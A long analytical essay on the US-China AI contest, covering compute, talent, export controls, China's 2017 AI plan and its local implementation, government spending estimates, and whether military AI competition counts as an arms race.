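Of Ding's four drivers (hardware, data, researchers and companies), Lee had expected data to matter most once computing power and talent were sufficient. Large language models did need enormous amounts of data, but developers trained them mainly on text and code from the public internet, much of it in English and open to companies everywhere. The data China had in abundance, such as hundreds of millions of records of meals and taxi rides, helped very little. China had more internet users throughout this period and still trailed, so the claim that the volume of user data would decide the contest was wrong.

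Data may yet help China in robotics and manufacturing. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued that Chinese factories and logistics networks were producing real-world data that developers could use to improve their models.

Computing power mattered much more. Developers need chips to try out ideas, train models and serve users. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in the large AI computing clusters that Epoch AI had identified, and China had about 15 per cent. Huxiu cited an estimate that a leading American laboratory had more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek.

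Even so, having more chips does not guarantee a lead. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 130 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used for V3.2-Exp, which came out less than three months later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, and V3.2-Exp scored 145. The first developer to reach a given level usually has to spend more, because later developers can learn from published methods and from the leading model's answers.

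China's researchers have done much to keep it so close. MacroPolo tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classed roughly the best fifth as top-tier. The share of this top tier working in China rose from 11 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. The United States kept a larger lead among the top 2 per cent. However, the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to The Next Web. China did have the shortage of top talent that Allen and Ding described in 2018 and 2019, but it eased faster than the shortage of chips.

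American companies also had far more money. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, although Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain. Much of the American money went into chips and data centres, so this advantage is hard to separate from the hardware advantage. The two together probably explain why American companies stayed ahead.

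### Did the forecasts change the outcome?

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. It closed several gaps in the rules a year later.

This policy grew partly out of the view that the United States and China were in an AI race. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. As Ding noted, the commissioners suggested that China was poised to overtake the United States in developing new AI, and pointed to highly cited papers and investment in start-ups as evidence. They recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Officials had other reasons for the restrictions, including China's use of advanced computing for weapons.

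The American lead is weaker evidence against the early alarm than it looks. Allen had called Chinese dominance likely unless American policy changed massively, and the 2022 restrictions were a massive change, though not the main one he had asked for. If warnings like his led the government to act, his forecast may have failed because of that action.

The restrictions cannot explain the whole gap, however, because China was already behind when it could still buy the best American chips. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the restrictions began, and Chinese companies did not match it until 2024.

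Supporters of the controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The disadvantage may also grow as AI does more of the work of AI research. Huxiu reported that Claude now led 26 per cent of research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1 per cent. A typical OpenAI researcher used AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer agents, which would help explain why the gap widened in late 2026.

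Opponents of the controls argue that scarcity forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasted American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese ones, which accept somewhat lower performance to spend much less on computing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* added that these constraints, along with government policy, had pushed Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most capable model. Because of the controls, Chinese chip designers such as Huawei also gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

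DeepSeek's success does not settle the argument, because the company trained the model behind R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules and could legally sell to China until late 2023. R1 is therefore much better evidence of what a skilled team could do with slightly weakened American chips than of what it could do without them. American companies can also adopt the efficient methods that DeepSeek publishes and apply them to many more chips.

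The US government also changed its policy, and in December 2025 it approved exports to China of Nvidia's second most advanced chip. The export controls probably slowed progress on the best Chinese models and made Chinese developers more efficient. Nobody can say how large either effect was, because we can't observe what Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

### Inventing AI and putting it to use

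Ding later argued that both camps had been asking a less important question. He thought the country that spread AI through its whole economy would gain more than the one that made the next breakthrough.

Ding's argument starts from the idea of a general-purpose technology, which keeps improving, has uses in many industries and brings its full benefits only after those industries change how they work. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once factory owners had reorganised their buildings around it. In his main historical case, the period from 1870 to 1914, he argues that the United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost all of its manufacturing, not because it dominated the most important inventions in electricity or chemicals.

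By this standard, Ding found China far behind. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese businesses had begun using data-based prediction by 2020. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and American companies and universities jointly wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts.

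Ding partly blamed government policy for slow adoption in China. Censorship and rules on storing data inside the country made foreign cloud services hard to use, and early draft rules for chatbots required developers to verify that their training data was true. He acknowledged that slow adoption is not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 per cent of Americans used ChatGPT every day.

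Much of this evidence predates the spread of chatbots, and newer figures are more favourable to China. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. According to CIW, China also accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the survey found China strong in AI for the physical world.

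These figures do not refute Ding, whose doubts concerned ordinary businesses. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, and the official survey counts someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question as a user. The June article on Huxiu partly supports Ding's doubts. It found Chinese models close to the American ones in Chinese conversation, document reading and short videos, but less reliable in long tasks with many steps. The author expected Chinese models to need another two to four years to win steady use by businesses worldwide.

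Lee's predictions about implementing AI so far look more accurate for factories and consumer services, and Ding's for business software. Ding measures success by productivity because he sees AI as a way for China to reverse a long slowdown. China's efficiency in turning labour and capital into output grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis, but by only 0.7 per cent a year from 2009 to 2018.

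## Was the plan a blueprint or a wish list?

Western readers disagreed from the start about how China's 2017 AI plan would work. Some thought Beijing would direct AI from the centre, as it had directed the building of high-speed railways. Others thought the State Council had written down what it wanted and left local officials and companies to pursue the parts that suited them. China's progress since 2017 does not show that the plan caused it. The interpretation of China's AI ambitions as a race depends partly on which group was right, because a government that can steer a whole industry is a stronger competitor than one that can only encourage it.

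### Central direction and its early critics

Laskai's *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in August 2017, gave the central-planning account. He thought the Chinese government was counting on central guidance as its main advantage, since it could coordinate more actors, spend more and start more ambitious projects than any other government. But he also wondered why Beijing needed a plan when ministries and large cities such as Shanghai and Tianjin already had AI policies, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily. His answer was that the science ministry wanted to regain control of high technology from rival ministries and the national academies. He feared that its new AI office would only add a layer of bureaucracy.

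Later versions of this account mostly dropped such doubts. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Zeng (2020) collected several of these versions, including a 2019 report to the US Congress which stated that most analysts saw a distinct advantage in China's "unified, whole-of-government effort".

DigiChina's translators had been more sceptical. In a commentary with colleagues, Rogier Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because landing someone on the Moon is one clear goal and the plan had dozens. He compared it to a list for Santa Claus, with little on how to get the presents except "throwing money at the problem". Even so, he expected the government to put considerable resources into it.

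Paul Triolo and Graham Webster asked whose interests the plan served. They saw in it the influence of a "waning" science ministry, which had tied AI to almost every other programme it ran. They thought private companies would lead, because those companies held the data and could pay for the best researchers. If China did well, they wrote, "it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". In the same commentary, Elsa Kania gave the state a larger role, pointing to the plan's detailed research agenda and its measures for recruiting and training specialists.

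In 2018, Jeffrey Ding listed the top-down account as the second of the myths he set out to correct. He granted that the central government had an important guiding role, but thought agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments were "all pursuing their own interests".

### From Beijing's list to a mayor's budget

In a February 2018 essay for MacroPolo, Matt Sheehan explained how a wish list could still change what people did. He first compared AI with China's high-speed rail network. Central officials had designed the network, and state-owned companies built most of it, laying 13,670 miles of track in a decade for about $360 billion. Beijing could not plan AI the same way, because AI is a collection of techniques with hundreds of uses and private companies were doing most of the work.

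The plan's layout reflects this difference. In English translation, the section on strategic objectives has 530 words, and the section on tasks has 6,704. Foreign readers concentrated on the objectives, which are too abstract to guide a mayor. The tasks are concrete and varied, including maritime robots, smart fisheries, parcel sorting and brain-inspired chips.

The prospect of promotion gave local officials a reason to act on the list. The Communist Party promotes local officials who do well in its evaluations. It does not publish its scoring rules, but Sheehan reasoned that once the State Council had endorsed AI, an AI project would help an official stand out. An ambitious official would therefore look for something on the list that the city could do, then subsidize it, buy it for a public agency or host a pilot project.

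Sheehan gave examples of how local governments supported AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture capital fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to every AI company that moved there. Police in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people across security cameras. The new city of Xiong'an worked with Baidu on self-driving vehicles. Such projects give companies customers and data, which attract new start-ups and private investment. With enough of them, China might reach the plan's headline goals without the central government choosing each project.

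Sheehan expected this approach to waste tens of billions of dollars, and he thought it suited the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones. Subsidies can speed up the adoption of a technology that already works, but deep learning came from a few researchers in a neglected field. He named AI chips and military projects as the main exceptions, where Beijing gave more direct orders.

The weakest part of his account is the effect of promotion, which he inferred from how the Party works and did not measure. But if he was right, calling the plan a wish list does not mean the policy was weak. Someone who feared Chinese competition in 2018 could have accepted his whole account and still been worried.

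### What the provinces did

Many of China's 31 provincial-level governments responded quickly. In May 2018, for example, Jiangsu's industry commission published measures to carry out both the State Council's plan and the industry ministry's, repeating the national phrase about building a "first-mover advantage". By Zeng's count, more than 15 provincial-level governments had put forward AI policies, 11 of them in 2017 and 2018.

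The provinces' output targets are good evidence against the blueprint reading. Zeng added up the 2020 targets for core AI industry in 11 provinces, and the total was 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai alone set a target of 100 billion, and Beijing, Guangdong, Sichuan and Zhejiang each set one of 50 billion. For related industries, 10 provinces planned a total of 2 trillion yuan, twice the national figure. If central planners had divided the national target among the provinces, the shares would have added up to it. Instead, these governments chose their own numbers, and they had an incentive to choose large ones.

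Zeng went further and argued that Beijing had merely raised existing local initiatives to the national level. Fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016. Local activity therefore began before the 2017 plan, but Beijing may still have prompted it. His example from Guangdong is a plan for intelligent manufacturing, published nine months after the State Council launched Made in China 2025. Some of the other early plans may also have been responses to earlier central programmes.

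Zeng is more convincing on what happened next, when the provinces competed for the same companies and specialists with tax breaks, cheap rent and grants. In 2018 more than eight provinces and cities held AI conferences, and they all wanted the same few famous entrepreneurs as speakers. Companies also began calling themselves AI companies. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that put the share of fake AI companies at "90% or even 99%". That figure is too loose to use as a measurement, but grants for AI companies did reward businesses for using the label.

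Private investors stopped following the government's lead. Financing for Chinese AI companies fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019, and 336 technology start-ups closed that year.

### How much did the government spend?

Estimates of Chinese public spending on AI differed by more than a factor of ten. The plan's figure of 1 trillion yuan for 2030 is a target for industrial output, not for spending. Allen wrote in February 2019 that national and local spending on AI was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion. VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated $12 billion for 2017 and at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*.

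In December 2019, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) provided the first of these estimates with a method that others could check. The two CSET researchers took China's 2018 research budgets from the finance ministry and multiplied each by the share that probably went to AI.

| Type of research | Total, 2018 (billion yuan) | Estimated AI share (%) | AI spending (billion yuan) |
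|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3 | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10 | 11–37 |
| Military research, if all undisclosed science spending was military | 185 | 1–10 | up to 19 |

For basic research, they searched grants from China's main science foundation for AI terms and found 1,268, worth 3.1 per cent of the foundation's grant money. For applied research, they read 40 calls for proposals, which described 594 projects. Only 22 explicitly involved AI or its methods. A looser definition that included robotics and "smart" systems raised the number to 85. They had no evidence about AI's share of military research, so they assumed it was similar to the civilian share.

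The upper limits add up to 58 billion yuan, or $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China had probably spent a few billion dollars, roughly on the scale of planned American spending for 2020. They had low to moderate confidence in that figure and more confidence that the total was not in the tens of billions. Their largest assumption was that a sample of calls represented all applied research. But even with the 13 per cent share from their looser definition, applied spending would have been about $7 billion.

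Allen's estimate can include subsidies, purchases and money for investment funds as well as research, so the two estimates do not strictly conflict. However, a regional commitment of 100 billion yuan may cover many years, which makes it a poor guide to spending in any one year. The total research spending cited in the 2018 House white paper is an even poorer guide to AI spending, since by CSET's estimate AI received only 3 to 9 per cent of the civilian research budget.

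By 2025 the Chinese government was probably spending more on AI than American federal and state governments, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, but American private investment was far larger than China's.

### What became of the guidance funds

Much of the money in the highest estimates is in guidance funds, which Chinese government bodies set up to draw private capital into favoured industries. Their announced size is a poor guide to their spending. CSET found in 2021 that officials had set up 1,741 funds by early 2020 with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but that the funds had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43 per cent. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (2023) also found that the funds raised significantly less than their targets.

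Stanford SCCEI's later *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, 23 per cent of it in AI-related companies. That is about $210 billion, or $21 billion a year, whereas Acharya and Arnold put such investment at a few billion dollars a year at most. The higher figure seems to support Allen, but most of the recipients can have had only a loose connection with AI. The Stanford figure covers 1.4 million "AI-related" companies, while the industry ministry counted only about 6,200 AI companies in the whole country in 2025.

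*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the Stanford brief, compared companies backed by government funds with those backed by private investors. Government funds operated in poorer provinces that private investors neglected, and they often chose AI companies that had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster than the privately funded ones, though from a lower base. Of the 4,115 companies that received both kinds of funding, 71 per cent received government money first.

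Private investors may have taken the government's choice as a signal. Officials may also have picked companies that would soon have found private money anyway, although the companies' weak early records make this less likely. It is unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost.

This system predated the plan. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, date its rapid growth from 2014 and trace it to a reform of the budget law. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy (2025), co-written by Sheehan, describes the plan as redirecting existing funds towards AI. Local governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018 and 115 a year from 2019.

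### Did the industry reach its output targets?

By official figures, China passed its 2025 target three years early and its 2030 target five years early.

| Period | Official figure for core AI industry (billion yuan) | Target (billion yuan) | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51 | – | over 2,600 |
| 2020 | – | over 150 | – |
| June 2022 | over 400 | – | over 3,000 |
| 2025 | over 1,200 | over 400 | over 6,200 |
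| 2030 | – | over 1,000 | – |

Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) takes the 2019 figure from a vice-minister's speech. Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022) attributes the next figure to the industry minister, and Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) attributes the latest to a later minister, Li Lecheng.

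The jump between 2019 and 2022 is hard to believe, because output grew about eightfold while the number of companies rose by roughly 15 per cent. The ministry treated this as genuine growth of 700 per cent, but the same Global Times report quoted a research centre that expected the core AI industry to exceed 600 billion yuan only in 2026, after growing by 24.8 per cent a year. That forecast implies about 250 billion yuan for 2022. The ministry and the research centre were probably measuring different things.

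Other official figures show the same pattern. A ministry institute put the AI industry at $43.4 billion (about 300 billion yuan) in 2020, according to Ukrainian News' *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020*. That is six times the core figure for the previous year. Xinhua Silk Road's *Burgeoning AI industry adds new impetus to Chinese economy* (2023) gave 508 billion yuan for 2022 but called it "added value". Added value excludes what companies buy from their suppliers, so it is smaller than the gross output in the plan.

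City figures also conflict. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) valued the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, which it called half of the national total. That would leave about 350 billion for the rest of the country. But Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) put the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, after growth of more than 30 per cent, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024 for Shanghai alone.

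China probably missed the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan if "core" had the narrow meaning that officials used for 2019, since output would have had to triple in a year. Most forecasts that Zeng collected were also far below that amount. China easily met the target by the broader measure.

There is less doubt that China met the 2025 target. In August 2026 the ministry's institute gave the same figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for the "AI industry", without the word "core", and reported that applications made up 55 per cent of the industry, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Even if all the applications fall outside the core, the remaining 540 billion yuan is above the 2025 target. But the claim to have reached the 2030 target early depends on counting applications as part of the core.

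### Where the state had more control

China's best-known AI companies fit the wish-list reading better than the blueprint reading. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund, and the Carnegie history describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by its success in 2025. It also records that ChatGPT had shown in 2022 that China was behind, despite years of heavy investment. The state still contributed to the companies' success by funding the universities that train their engineers. Z.ai began as a spin-off from one of those universities, Tsinghua.

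The central government did give detailed orders for research. A 2020 draft call for proposals under the national AI megaproject, *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, asked for a brain-inspired network of at least a million artificial neurons that could learn from far fewer labelled examples. Its next topic was spiking neural networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells. China's leading language models use neither approach, so on these topics the industry did not take the direction the planners specified.

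Chips are the strongest evidence of central direction. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the national semiconductor fund grew from 138.7 billion yuan in its first round to 344 billion in 2024. The first round supported particular companies at each stage of production, including the chipmaker SMIC and the memory manufacturer YMTC. This is much closer to how Beijing built railways. But the fund dates from 2014, before the AI plan, so it is evidence of the Chinese state's capabilities rather than the plan's effects.

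The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 revived the disagreement. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, presented it as part of a "new national system" that commits the state to AGI, or human-level general AI. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, read it as a plan for using roughly today's AI throughout the economy. He pointed out that the policy does not attribute the promised changes to AGI and contains little about the most advanced models. He could not rule out a separate, hidden AGI programme. The published text better supports his reading, since the adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 concern the use of devices and agents.

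Sheehan now described such policies as "call-and-response". Beijing announces a priority, and officials, companies, investors and even parents choosing what their children will study respond to it. The planning commission runs AI Plus and can most easily mobilise state-owned companies, so the state has a larger role than it did among the start-ups of 2017. But local governments are now less able to respond. Government revenue fell from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, largely because local governments earned less from selling land. Investment in private Chinese AI companies peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and was $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan thought that years of erratic regulation had also made investors less willing to follow the government's lead.

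### Separating the plan from the trend

Sheehan watched the response to the 2017 plan in China and talked to entrepreneurs, investors and students. He believes the plan had a real effect on start-ups and research, but thinks nobody can fully separate that effect from existing momentum. Chinese research was growing before the plan. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that China passed the United States in the number of AI papers in 2015, and Cady and Etzioni had put the date at 2006. Investment in AI was also rising around the world, so comparing China before and after July 2017 would credit the plan with the effects of a global boom.

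Economists often deal with this problem by using a "difference-in-differences" comparison:

effect = (change in the group the policy targeted) − (change in a similar group it did not target)

The second term removes growth that would have happened anyway, provided the two groups were on the same path before the policy. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, applied this method to the financial reports of listed Chinese companies. A suitable comparison group is hard to find for the AI plan because the State Council addressed every province at once, and at least 14 already had plans of their own.

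Researchers could test the plan's effect by comparing start-ups and patents in the applications named in the State Council's long task list with those in similar applications it left out. If the named applications grew no faster after July 2017, the plan probably added little. Researchers could also test Sheehan's promotion mechanism, which predicts that officials with a chance of advancement started more AI projects than officials close to retirement. Among companies, they could compare applicants that narrowly won a subsidy with those that narrowly missed one.

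AI Plus may provide a clearer test of whether local spending drives the spread of AI, because some cities are much shorter of cash than others. If AI spreads as fast in cities that cannot afford subsidies as in similar cities that can, local spending probably did not drive its spread after 2017 either.

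## Was it an arms race?

Many American readers of the 2017 plan worried most about what China's armed forces would do with AI. Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than journalists do, to mean a build-up in which two states arm because of each other. By that definition, there was no AI arms race from 2017 to 2019. The Chinese military was studying American work on AI and had begun its own, but neither country was spending much on AI weapons.

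### The definition

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at CNAS, applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race to AI. Under this definition, two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25 per cent.

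A country can modernise its forces with a particular rival in mind without being in an arms race. Evidence of an AI arms race would be military budgets growing fast in both countries, largely because of AI weapons, and programmes that each government started in response to the other's. China publishes little about its military spending on AI, so the first analysts mostly studied what Chinese officers wrote.

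### What Chinese officers were writing

The fullest early study was *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report of November 2017. Kania read openly available Chinese government plans, press reports, patents and articles by military academics. She found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was watching the United States closely. Its researchers followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy for regaining a military edge through AI and robotics. They also analysed Deep Green, an American project from the mid-2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and offer commanders options. The PLA had fallen behind when the United States brought information technology into warfare, and it feared another "generational gap".

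Kania's title comes from Chinese writers who expected a battlefield "singularity", when combat would become too fast for human minds. Machines would then make the decisions, and commanders would supervise them instead of approving each one. Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the American military to remove people from decisions entirely, but she also gave reasons to doubt this. Chinese commanders dislike delegating, so they might trust a machine no more than a junior officer. The Communist Party, to which the PLA answers, also had reason to be wary of unpredictable software. Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party.

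She was careful not to overstate what her sources showed. As far as she could tell, the PLA had no formal AI strategy, its officers probably disagreed, and its thinking was still at the stage of "speculation and experimentation". She could not judge how well the reported systems worked. An article in a military journal is much better evidence of its author's interests than of what the army will buy.

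Kania warned that competition "could result in destabilizing arms race dynamics". A day after her report appeared, The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) treated the race as already under way, describing China as "no longer a distant second in the AI arms race".

The 2017 plan is better evidence of official intentions than a journal article. Its paragraph on military-civil fusion is explicit that AI technology was to "become quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation", in the translation Allen quoted. Xi Jinping had taken charge of a new commission for military-civil fusion in early 2017. Kania also found companies already working with the PLA. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had been licensed to do business with it since 2014, and the PLA had used video technology from the camera maker Hikvision to record and analyse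 training exercises.

She also described obstacles. The PLA had tended to buy from state arms manufacturers, private companies had trouble meeting military standards, and some did not want military work. Software trained on civilian data might need retraining on military data, which the PLA would struggle to collect and share. The plan's military passages are good evidence that China wanted to use civilian AI for defence, as the United States did, but they set no targets for weapons or military spending.

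### Research centres, drones and a prediction for 2025

In February 2019 Allen pointed to two research centres that China's National University of Defense Technology had set up in early 2018, one for AI and one for unmanned systems. Each soon had more than 100 researchers. Together they formed one of the largest government AI research organisations in the world, although DeepMind alone employed about 700 people.

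Allen also described a Chinese theory of why AI favoured China. A country that is behind in one generation of technology can sometimes skip it and adopt the next one sooner, as poorer countries did when they went straight to mobile phones. Chinese strategists expected the United States to keep spending on aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft because companies and politicians had an interest in them. The PLA had to replace much of its equipment anyway, so it could invest in cheap, long-range unmanned submarines that threatened the carriers. This "leapfrog" thinking is the part of Allen's report that most resembles an arms race, since China was choosing weapons to defeat American ones. But armed forces also plan against a rival's weapons in ordinary times, and such planning alone does not meet Wallace's definition.

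China was already exporting armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Operators controlled most of them remotely, but the manufacturer Ziyan advertised on its website that its Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram drone that could carry missiles or machine guns, could carry out "targeted precision strikes" autonomously. It was unclear from the website whether a person still chose the target. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania found that weapons marketed as autonomous or "intelligentized" built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to evaluate.

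Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defence company, made the boldest forecast. In October 2018 he told a conference in Beijing that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting". He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, would be commonplace by 2025.

He was right that armies would use such weapons. Arbel and Tokson wrote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (May 2026) that both Russia and Ukraine had deployed drones able to identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But people still piloted most of the drones in that war, and very large numbers of soldiers were fighting. It was therefore an exaggeration to call such weapons "commonplace" in 2025, and a battlefield without people was far off.

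The verdict also depends on how autonomous weapons are defined. Ships have long carried defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, so on a loose definition autonomous weapons were common before Zeng spoke. At the United Nations in April 2018, China had proposed a definition that hardly any weapon would meet even now. Allen thought it was so narrow that a ban based on it would be useless.

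### Objections to the label

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, objected that AI is not a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he compared it to electricity and the combustion engine. Similar image-recognition software can label holiday photographs or search drone video for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Pascal and Hwang asked what the two countries were supposed to be racing towards, since machine learning was a set of tools with uses ranging from recognising objects to composing symphonies. They expected it to improve drones and battlefield awareness only gradually.

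These are good reasons not to call all AI development an arms race, but they do not rule out an arms race in its military uses. Steel and steam power also had many civilian uses, and Britain and Germany relied on both in their naval race before the First World War.

Horowitz expected military competition among many countries. In *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he announced that an AI arms race was coming, then argued that there would be many such races. In 2016, private investment in AI in North America was more than ten times the US government's unclassified spending on it. If companies make the advances, other countries can buy or copy them, and the first army to use them gains little lasting advantage. Horowitz thought the strongest powers would pull ahead if the important military uses had no civilian equivalent, or if computing power became too expensive for everyone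 else.

Each outcome has since occurred in a different part of the field. Russia and Ukraine deployed autonomous drones without leading the world in AI. The German company Helsing makes AI strike drones, and Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggested that defence spending might soon weaken the assumption that only the United States and China can compete. But the most capable general-purpose models still come almost entirely from those two countries, largely because such models are so expensive to build.

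Justin Sherman, a fellow at New America, argued against the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss. In *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, published in Nextgov in March 2019, he pointed out that Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, while American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing. An AI system that predicted cancer better could help patients in both countries. He feared that broad export controls would cut American universities and businesses off from money and knowledge, but he still wanted stronger action against Chinese theft of American technology.

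The two industries have since become less connected, partly because of the export controls Sherman warned about. But interdependence was never strong evidence against an arms race, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners while they were building up their navies. Sherman's point about shared benefits remains more convincing, because a medical advance in one country doesn't make patients in the other worse off.

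Neither country has won permanently. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line and that a leader often helps its rivals by showing them what is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips. The lead in chipmaking machines weakens their case, because the best AI models depend on chips from those machines. The United States may be able to stay ahead for a long time, even if it can't win permanently.

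### The danger of hurrying

Other critics worried more about what the label might make governments do than about whether it was accurate. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, but thought either could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. Zwetsloot and colleagues feared that a return to Cold War thinking would lead armies to use accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous technology by mistake. They wanted policy to rest on solid intelligence and suspected that Kai-Fu Lee's commercial examples revealed little about military power. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Scharre called the perception of a race a greater danger than falling behind.

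Scharre later used the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, to show the danger of hurrying. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. No foreign rival set the schedule, so armed forces can skip tests even without a race, though fear of a rival would add to the pressure.

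Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis had defined in 1978 to mean that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states then respond. As deputy defense secretary, Robert Work gave an example. If an enemy let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the machines often chose badly, the United States would have to decide whether to do the same. Both countries could end up, at little extra cost, with weapons that neither fully controlled. The damage from military AI therefore does not depend on the large budgets that Wallace's definition requires.

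Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* similarly found the arms race comparison misleading but the military security dilemma "acute". Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead. That term describes the commercial and scientific contest better, but makes the military one easier to overlook.

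### Spending and weapons since 2019

Estimates of military spending on AI vary widely, because analysts disagree about what to count.

| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US defence research related to AI, estimated by Bloomberg Government | 2020 | $5 billion |
| Pentagon budget request for AI | 2021 | about $0.8 billion |
| Pentagon budget request for AI | 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| Chinese military spending on AI, estimated by CSET | 2020 | over $1.6 billion |

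In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre used the first figure, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and concluded that AI spending was far too small for an arms race. Transformer reported the two budget requests. The Chinese estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study in which Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI-related contracts that the PLA and state arms companies had awarded in 2020. The true total may be higher because public contracts leave out secret purchases.

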